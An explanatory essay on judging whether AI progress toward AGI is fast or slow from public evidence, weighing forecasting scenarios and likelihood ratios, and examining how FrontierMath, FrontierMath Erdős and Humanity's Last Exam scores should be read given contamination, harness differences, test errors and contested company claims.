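# Telling fast from slow AI progress by public signs: reasoning benchmarks, real work and consistent benefits

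## What fast and slow progress predict, and what makes a sign useful

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the work people do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and informed people disagree by decades about when they will succeed. The companies can study their systems before release and see how their own staff use them. Everyone else has to rely on published test scores, released products, users' reports and statistics on spending and output. How can someone with only this public evidence tell whether progress toward AGI is fast or slow?

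Some people in the AI industry think superintelligence might arrive in 2028, while people at the other extreme put it 15, 20 or 25 years away, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Some of the gap comes from definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review. But people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

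Opinion also swings. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, short forecasts became popular in the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, scepticism returned in the second half of 2025, and by early 2026 many experts again thought an explosion of progress was imminent. Meanwhile, the systems had improved gradually. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his median forecasts from late 2029 to mid 2028. The forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Observers can guard against these swings by writing down beforehand what they would expect to see if progress were fast and if it were slow.

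### Two scenarios

In January 2025, Steve Newman described the slowest path for AI progress he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could seriously propose, then looked for where the two differ (*Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman 2025). He also posted the essay, lightly edited, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Newman describes himself in *About This Blog* as a co-founder of Writely, the startup that became Google Docs.

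He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that people create in the future. A system would fail this standard if it cost ten times as much as a human worker, or if it were superb at programming and mathematics but mediocre at everything else. In the fast scenario, AI meets the standard within a few years, while in the slow scenario it still hasn't done so by the mid-2030s.

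In the slow scenario, AI still improves considerably, but the approach that drove progress from 2018 to 2023, training larger models on more data, runs into trouble. Good new data becomes hard to find, and larger models become hard to justify. Reasoning models become the source of gains instead. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the first were OpenAI's o1 and o3. Their scores keep rising on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. But the gains stay within neatly bounded problems with definite answers.

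AI gains might stay concentrated in tasks with checkable answers because of how developers produce them. In Wiblin's account, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks has a model make many attempts at a problem whose result a program can check, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests. Training then reinforces whatever the model did on the attempts that worked. Most jobs offer no such check because they consist largely of messy tasks, with unclear goals, scattered information, other people involved and feedback that is slow or ambiguous. As of July 2026, Wiblin thought nobody outside the companies knew whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on messy ones.

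Newman's slow scenario assumes that it mostly does not. Tasks that take a person more than a few hours are especially hard for AI, because choosing among many possible steps requires strategy and taste that nobody knows how to train, and because models can't make good use of information outside themselves. Agents (systems that pursue a goal for a long time with little supervision) lose track of what they are doing and fall for scams. Solving these problems takes breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, and those come only every few years. AI tools only double the speed of the researchers looking for them. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has upset some large companies and job markets, but society is otherwise much the same. Newman leaves out wars, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause, any of which could slow AI regardless of how hard the problem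 is.

In the fast scenario, machine-generated data makes up for the shortage of human writing. AI tools make the people who build the training systems more productive, and the better systems that result raise productivity again. By then, computing power can substitute for both data and talent. For a while, AI far exceeds human ability at self-contained mathematics and coding problems but is still weak at much else, including setting a research agenda. Even so, companies can run so many experiments that they stumble on ways forward. Some of these advances let models keep and revise notes on a complex task, or continue learning while they work. Others let models handle problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman admitted that he had no clear idea how this last advance would happen on a short schedule, but he included it because the scenario doesn't work without it.

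Even here he doubted that AGI would arrive before the end of 2028. He counted one major breakthrough, reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning that the models themselves had written, in the 22 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the expected release of o3 in January 2025. He thought AGI needed several more, so it should take at least twice as long again, until the autumn of 2028 at the earliest. For AGI to arrive sooner, more or less all of three things would have to happen: a lucky run of large breakthroughs within about two years, threshold effects by which small improvements in training bring large ones in planning and robustness, and very rapid gains in efficiency to overcome the limits on chip production. The argument is rough, as he seems to have known, because it rests on a single interval and on a count of missing breakthroughs that another observer could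 easily put at one or at ten.

### The signs Newman proposed

From the differences between the scenarios Newman drew up a list of things the public should be able to see if AI is on the fast path:

- Progress on reasoning is real, sustained and broadly applicable.
- Developers extend the training methods that worked for mathematics and code to tasks without clear right and wrong answers, and the models also become more reliable at mathematics and code.
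- AI manages work that does not fit into a tidy chat session. His example is drafting a company's next marketing campaign, for which the system must dig product details, brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns out of various internal sources.
- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and are harder to trick.
- Agents come into wide use in open settings such as the public internet, and keep to a sensible plan for hours at a time, with months in prospect.
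- Users hand over longer and longer tasks and find the wait and the cost worthwhile.
- Adoption spreads beyond the enthusiasts who will rearrange their work to suit a new tool.
- Some company releases a model larger than its contemporaries that is better on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, preferably before the end of 2025.
- Capital spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
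- Unexpected breakthroughs on a par with the reasoning models arrive about once a year.

He expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026 if AGI was only a few years off. (By July 2026, on Wiblin's reading, the record was mixed, with useful agents ahead of his expectations and messy real-world work still going badly.)

He explained the item on reasoning most fully. When he wrote, OpenAI had announced o3 with remarkable results but had not released it. Progress would be real if people who used o3 found it as capable as its reported scores suggested on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It would also have to impress them consistently, which he believed o1 had not done. Progress would be sustained if at least one more major step followed in 2025, possibly reaching unambiguously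 superhuman scores on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. By superhuman he meant scoring higher, on average, than elite specialists would if each problem went to a specialist in its field. Progress would be broadly applicable if people benefited outside mathematics, science and coding. Mixed reports, hit-and-miss performance and narrow benefits through 2025 would mean that fundamental capabilities had hardly advanced since GPT-4.

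Scores alone are not enough, because they can rise or stall for reasons that have little to do with ability. One reason is contamination, the exposure of a model to test questions or answers before the test. Sarma and colleagues cite research on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, number of attempts and instructions. Developers often report results with non-standard instructions, and outside evaluators often measure substantially lower scores for the same model. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in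 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, where the test can register little further progress even if models are still improving.

The breadth of AI progress is harder to observe than a benchmark score. Julius Simonelli, who read Newman's draft, asked how anyone could know that o1 and o3 had not improved at tasks without definite answers, since performance on such tasks is by definition hard to measure. Newman's reply was candid but rather thin. He cited general impressions, OpenAI's own statement that o1 was mainly an advance in mathematics, science and coding, and a vague memory of some other benchmarks. He also passed on a few anecdotes that suggested the opposite. In an August 2025 follow-up, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he added that benchmarks simplify the output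 of a task as well as the input. A test marks code correct if it produces the right results, even if the code is needlessly long or duplicates code elsewhere in the program, and over time those faults can ruin a project.

### The sign that outsiders may not see

Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI is speeding up AI research. He left it off his list because he did not know whether anyone outside the leading companies could see the answer. The fast scenario depends on this speedup more than on anything else. If AI does little for AI research, progress can go only as fast as human researchers and their budgets allow.

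Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for information from inside AI companies. AI research includes thinking up ideas, choosing among them, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing tests mainly cover the software engineering. The tests also measure what AI could take over, which may differ from what a company has handed to it. To find that out, it would help to know how researchers spend their hours, how a company divides its computing power, how much it spends on computing compared with staff, and which decisions it leaves to AI. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but the rest has to come from the companies. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures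 and logs of code changes, are proprietary.

By 2026 the companies had begun to publish a little data. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each member of staff was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. Wiblin was impressed but cautious, mainly because coding is only one part of research and takes up less of people's time as AI does more of it. Anthropic's evidence on research judgement was weaker. In cases the company had picked because a human researcher had gone in the wrong direction, its Mythos model proposed a better one 64% of the time. Where the researcher thought the decision had been a strong one, the figure fell to 20%. AI systems judged the proposals in these tests. The published figures are therefore strongest on coding, where the slow scenario also expects AI to do well. More automation also doesn't guarantee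 faster progress, since Sarma and colleagues allow that it may only be enough to maintain the present pace.

The first comment under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* considered a scenario in which AI automates most of a research engineer's job and makes a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter thought scaling up existing methods might be enough to get there, gave it about a 20% chance by January 2027, and argued that full automation could follow quickly without anything that looked like a breakthrough from outside. A second commenter replied that AI research is limited by computing power and the judgement of senior researchers, so even very fast AI engineers would at most double its pace. If the first commenter is right, an outsider who waits for visible breakthroughs every year before concluding that progress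 is fast could miss the acceleration.

### How much a sign is worth

An observation helps to decide between the scenarios only so far as one of them makes it more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if progress is fast, divided by its probability if progress is slow, and Bayes' rule turns it into a change of opinion:

odds on fast after the observation = odds on fast before × likelihood ratio

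Suppose an observer starts out thinking fast and slow progress are equally likely, and considers two possible results, with probabilities invented for this example. The observer expects a record score on some mathematics test with probability 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so a record moves the odds of fast progress from 1:1 to 1.125:1, and its probability from 50% to only about 53%. The observer expects an AI system to run a small business at a profit for a year with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. This ratio is 6, so a profitable year moves the odds from 1:1 to 6:1 and the probability from 50% to about 86%, even though the observer thought this result less likely than the record in either case.

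By the same numbers, if the record score doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2, which halves the odds of fast progress. The absence of a result that everybody expects is considerably stronger evidence than its arrival, which is only weak evidence.

Newman's slow scenario predicts ever more impressive results on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. High scores on bounded problems, like the invented record score, therefore do little to distinguish slow progress from fast. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about the wider dispute over whether current methods will suffice. Both camps expect benchmark gains to continue, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to genuinely new tasks. Wiblin reasoned this way when OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry. He left his forecast more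 or less unchanged because he already expected AI to excel at a subject in which a program can check the answers. Sudden flashes of insight in a model's working would have changed his forecast more, since developers do not directly reward models for having them.

Benchmark scores become somewhat more useful when they come with a date, because a sign without one can hardly distinguish fast progress from slow. In the slow scenario, models may eventually reach a superhuman score on FrontierMath, but reasoning models improve less rapidly than enthusiasts expected at the end of 2024. The same score is therefore stronger evidence of fast progress in 2025 than in 2032.

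None of these probabilities comes from a measurement. Two careful people may assign different probabilities to the same event and rightly draw different conclusions from it. Wiblin remarks that how far the news of 2026 should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster originally predicted. But to do the calculation, both people have to estimate how likely the event would be if progress were slow, as well as if it were fast. Someone excited by a new result has usually thought about how well it fits fast progress and much less about how well it fits slow progress.

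### Leading and lagging signs

A leading indicator differs between the two scenarios before the outcome arrives, while a lagging indicator differs only once the outcome is under way. National productivity is the standard example of a lagging indicator. Electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, as Sarma and colleagues note, and research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects from AI through early 2024. Flat statistics in the early years are about equally probable on both paths, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A large and lasting jump in productivity would be strong evidence of fast progress, but it would come after the outcome was already clear to most people.

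Habit, regulation and entrenched interests could slow the adoption of AI in most of the economy even if AI is progressing fast. Newman would not count this against rapid progress unless the same obstacles also impeded the development of AI itself. He made a partial exception for habit, because a sufficiently flexible system should be able to adapt to a job as a new employee does, without requiring others to change how they work. If inertia alone keeps people from using AI, then AI is probably still not very flexible. Adoption beyond enthusiasts is therefore a leading sign of flexibility, though its effect on national output will come later.

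Spending on data centres is also an early sign, but of a different sort, because it shows what resources developers will have and how confident the largest companies are. Some of those companies know things the public does not, though they can still be wrong. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment among the more robust signals, but they also warn of bubbles.

Which signs appear first also depends on where acceleration starts. If each improvement reaches customers before the next one is ready, users' reports and adoption will show the change while AGI is still some way off. If AI first transforms research inside a few companies, capabilities could advance a lot before customers see the new systems. Users' reports would then lag along with the productivity figures, and the public would have only tests of the models the companies had chosen to release.

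## Reading a score on a hard mathematics test

The first sign on Newman's list was gains in reasoning, and one of the tests he planned to watch was FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A percentage on such a test means little until the reader knows who ran it, which version they used, with what harness and budget, who had seen the problems beforehand, and how many problems the score is based on. FrontierMath is useful for learning these checks because each has mattered to some published score.

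### How the test works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, and experts vetted them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, as research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, of which Epoch published ten as samples, and 50 in Tier 4, of which it published two. Epoch normally reports scores on the remaining 290 and 48.

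The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program then marks the answer, giving one point if it is correct and none if it is wrong or missing. In Epoch's standard harness, the model can use up to a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message.

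Nobody marks the reasoning behind an answer, which keeps marking cheap and objective but lets a model earn the point without a proof, or by a route the problem's author did not foresee. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but probably not the one the author wanted to test.

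### The o3 claim

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and said it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation on each problem.

The public learned on the same day that OpenAI had helped pay for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that an agreement barred Epoch from revealing the funding until the o3 announcement, when Epoch disclosed it in a footnote to a revised version of its paper. A post on the forum LessWrong complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that most of them had believed only Epoch would use their work. For a reader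 of scores, contamination was a greater worry than the secrecy, because a sponsor that held the questions and answers could train its own model on them.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch remained free to test any company's model and publish the result. It had needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly, but it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for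 the score until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems, a set it was still putting together. In December 2024, the public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the score was accurate and that it had not trained on the problems.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath. A report carried by BusinessGhana collects explanations for why this was below the higher score OpenAI had reported in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computation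 or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and Epoch had tested on 290. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

The change of problems probably cannot account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 failed every problem that Epoch added, those 45 answers would still come to 15.5% of 290. More computation, a better harness or a stronger model would have to explain the rest. The scores could differ this much without any dishonesty, because OpenAI measured the most it could get out of an unreleased system, while Epoch measured roughly what a customer could get four months later.

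### Versions of the test

The 2026 revision changed the benchmark much more than the switch from 180 problems to 290 did. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. It had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 in the benchmark.

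Epoch made some smaller repairs in January that show the effects of such errors. In one Tier 4 problem, the marking program was at fault, so Epoch could re-mark the old answers. In another, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%. Epoch also found that several models had correctly answered one of the public sample problems as printed, but the printed version was not what its author had meant.

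With this many errors in the test, even a flawless system could not be expected to score 100%. If every error cost a correct solver the point, a flawless system would have scored 57% on the original Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on the original Tier 4. The real maximum may have been higher, since some errors may not have prevented a solver from reaching the stored answer. Even so, when GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in early 2026, it may have been much nearer the maximum than it appeared. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated the limit of the models of that time from many repeated runs, in which the models together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Errors in the test very likely accounted for part of that limit.

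Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose on the corrected version, but their order stayed much the same. Old comparisons between models are therefore still roughly right, but old scores are too low. The trend over time is more misleading, because scores would have flattened as models neared the false ceiling and jumped when the version changed, making progress seem to slow and then speed up. To measure the rate of progress, an observer has to use scores from a single version, or find models that Epoch has run on both and subtract the difference.

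### Tools, budget and attempts

Even on the same version of the test, the harness can matter more than the model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch got 11% with its own harness. OpenAI also reported a score of more than 28% on what was then the hardest tier, only slightly below the overall score, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the others.

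Epoch also changed its harness in November 2025, raising the token budget tenfold because models kept running out. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so some of the gains on a chart that includes older models may come from the larger budget. Technical failures can also lower a score. In Epoch's test of xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, the model solved one of the 48 problems, or 2%. Network errors and time-outs affected 8 problems, and Epoch generally counted such failures as wrong answers.

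Web search is another advantage that a percentage score doesn't show. In Epoch's repeated runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, and it was the only system in those runs that could search the web. Epoch considers searching fair because the problems are not public and none can be solved just by looking something up. Even so, a score achieved with web search is not directly comparable to one achieved without it.

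The score also depends on the number of attempts. A "pass@N" score counts a problem as solved if any one of N attempts succeeds. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. This figure is a fair guide to what a model might do for a user who can recognise a right answer among 32 candidates. Most users can't, so the single-attempt score is the relevant one for them.

In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, a research system built from cooperating agents, scored 48% on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The test was run about as independently as an outsider can hope for. But the developers set no limit on the number of model calls or tokens, so this record score can't be compared directly with scores from Epoch's standard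 harness.

### Problems that OpenAI had seen

OpenAI's privileged access continued after the o3 affair. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI still had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has than on those Epoch kept from it.

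On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved only 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but 55% of the rest. Epoch judged neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar Tier 4 result for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 10 of the other 20. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, but the Tier 4 results show no sign that OpenAI's models benefited from OpenAI's access.

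A competitor's scores are more reassuring. When the corrected version appeared in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its developer, Anthropic, did not have OpenAI's access to the problems, so a company can evidently reach very high scores without it.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

The fewer problems a test has, the more each one moves the percentage. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro took the Tier 4 record with 13%, which put it ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by exactly one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* rightly described the lead as not statistically significant. A rough margin of error comes from the usual formula for a proportion, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of problems:

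standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% on the 48 problems of Tier 4 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two models on that tier could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38% on the 290 problems of Tiers 1 to 3 has a smaller standard error of 3 points.

The Tier 4 record nevertheless climbed far beyond any margin of error. Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages.

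| Date | System | Version | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | 1 | 2 or 3 | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 1 | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

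The first and last figures come from a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public, so scores are based on the other 41. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so a score of 97.6% means the model failed one problem. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, later solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A better model could now beat the record by at most one problem.

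The steepest rise in the table, from 48% to 88% within about a month, is also the least reliable, because the system, the harness and the version all changed at once. The overall rise is still not an artefact, since scores had already climbed from 13% to 48% on the first version, with its errors still in place. Epoch, which made the test, had said that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", but the tier lasted only 14 months.

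This is some evidence for the fast scenario, mostly because of the timing. Newman had hoped for superhuman scores during 2025. The models missed that date, though errors in the test make it harder to say by how much. They reached or nearly reached superhuman scores the following year, much sooner than his slow scenario suggests. But FrontierMath consists entirely of checkable problems, at which AI excels in both scenarios.

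### Problems that nobody has solved

Every FrontierMath problem in these tiers has an answer that its author already knows. Open problems have no known answer, so they are a better test of whether the skill carries over to research, but results on them are easier to misreport. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website the problems came from, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This literature search was useful, but it did not show that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

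The unit distance result of May 2026 was a more significant achievement. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians widely believed that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. An unreleased OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that reaches this rate for some fixed δ, and Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a companion paper, so an outsider can rely on the result. It remained unknown how many other problems the model had tried, and at what cost.

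Epoch designed a new benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, partly to answer that. Bloom chose 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that he thought were both difficult and significant. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours to work.

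GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought its total to five. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved its two original problems in all ten of its attempts at them, but it solved the other three in only four attempts out of ten. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems yielded no solutions. Astra was close to solving 98% of Tier 4 at about the same time, so the gap between hard problems with known answers and open problems is still large.

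Astra would probably score higher than 3% if it could write its proofs in ordinary prose instead of Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages, but its formal version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. A system might find a proof and then use up its budget translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The list is valuable here because Bloom fixed it beforehand, so readers can see what share was solved in about two months. They can't calculate that share when a company announces only solved problems of its own choosing. However, nobody held the solvers to a budget of $300.

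### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, nearly all the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

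Most of this has yet to be checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's account.

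A correct result is not necessarily significant. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. Others were more enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said that the day of the release began a new era for mathematics.

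A Lean certificate guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one in the headline. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two.

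On 26 October, OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, and called this part of another prize problem. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this type of existence proof unless further results accompany it. If the objection is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the code has no errors.

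Cost is uncertain too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on Navier-Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computation. OpenAI denies the allegations. If that figure is roughly right, the result is little evidence of what a mathematician with an ordinary subscription can do.

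It makes sense for an outsider who cannot read the proofs to treat the release as many claims of uneven quality, and to give most weight to those that independent experts have confirmed. That still leaves a good deal, since the unit distance result has held up and Epoch counts a quarter of Bloom's list as solved. In January 2025 few people would have expected either by this date. The slow scenario does not obviously predict new research results, but it is compatible with them because a program can check proofs too.

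### What mathematicians acknowledge

Mathematicians' own papers offer a less dramatic sign. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Tara Abrishami of Epoch found that 4% of the mathematics preprints on arXiv, the main public archive, acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August the share was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Most of these authors don't sell AI models, and their papers cover the whole field, including the many problems that no company would announce.

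The figures count only disclosed use, so they could rise without any change in use if more authors disclosed it. Mathematicians were arguing publicly about AI in those months, and in June a group released guidelines to protect the discipline (Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*), so some authors who had used AI without saying so in April may have disclosed it in August. An acknowledgement may also cover anything from a tidied paragraph to the main idea of a proof, which makes the 6% more informative than the 25%. Even with a generous allowance for increased disclosure, a sixfold rise in four months suggests that many mathematicians began to find the systems worth using in 2026.

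## Reading scores on broad reasoning tests: Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath tests only mathematics. Newman also planned to watch Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers more than a hundred subjects. Another well-known benchmark, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles and games that need almost no specialist knowledge. Scores on HLE and ARC-AGI rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, but both are hard to interpret. Many of HLE's official answers are wrong or disputed, and changing the harness can move an ARC-AGI score by more than 35 points.

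### How the organisers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, published HLE in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for all the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. About 14% include an image. A language model checks each answer against the answer key.

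The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that the leading models of the day failed. If a question needed an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this standard and went on to human reviewers.

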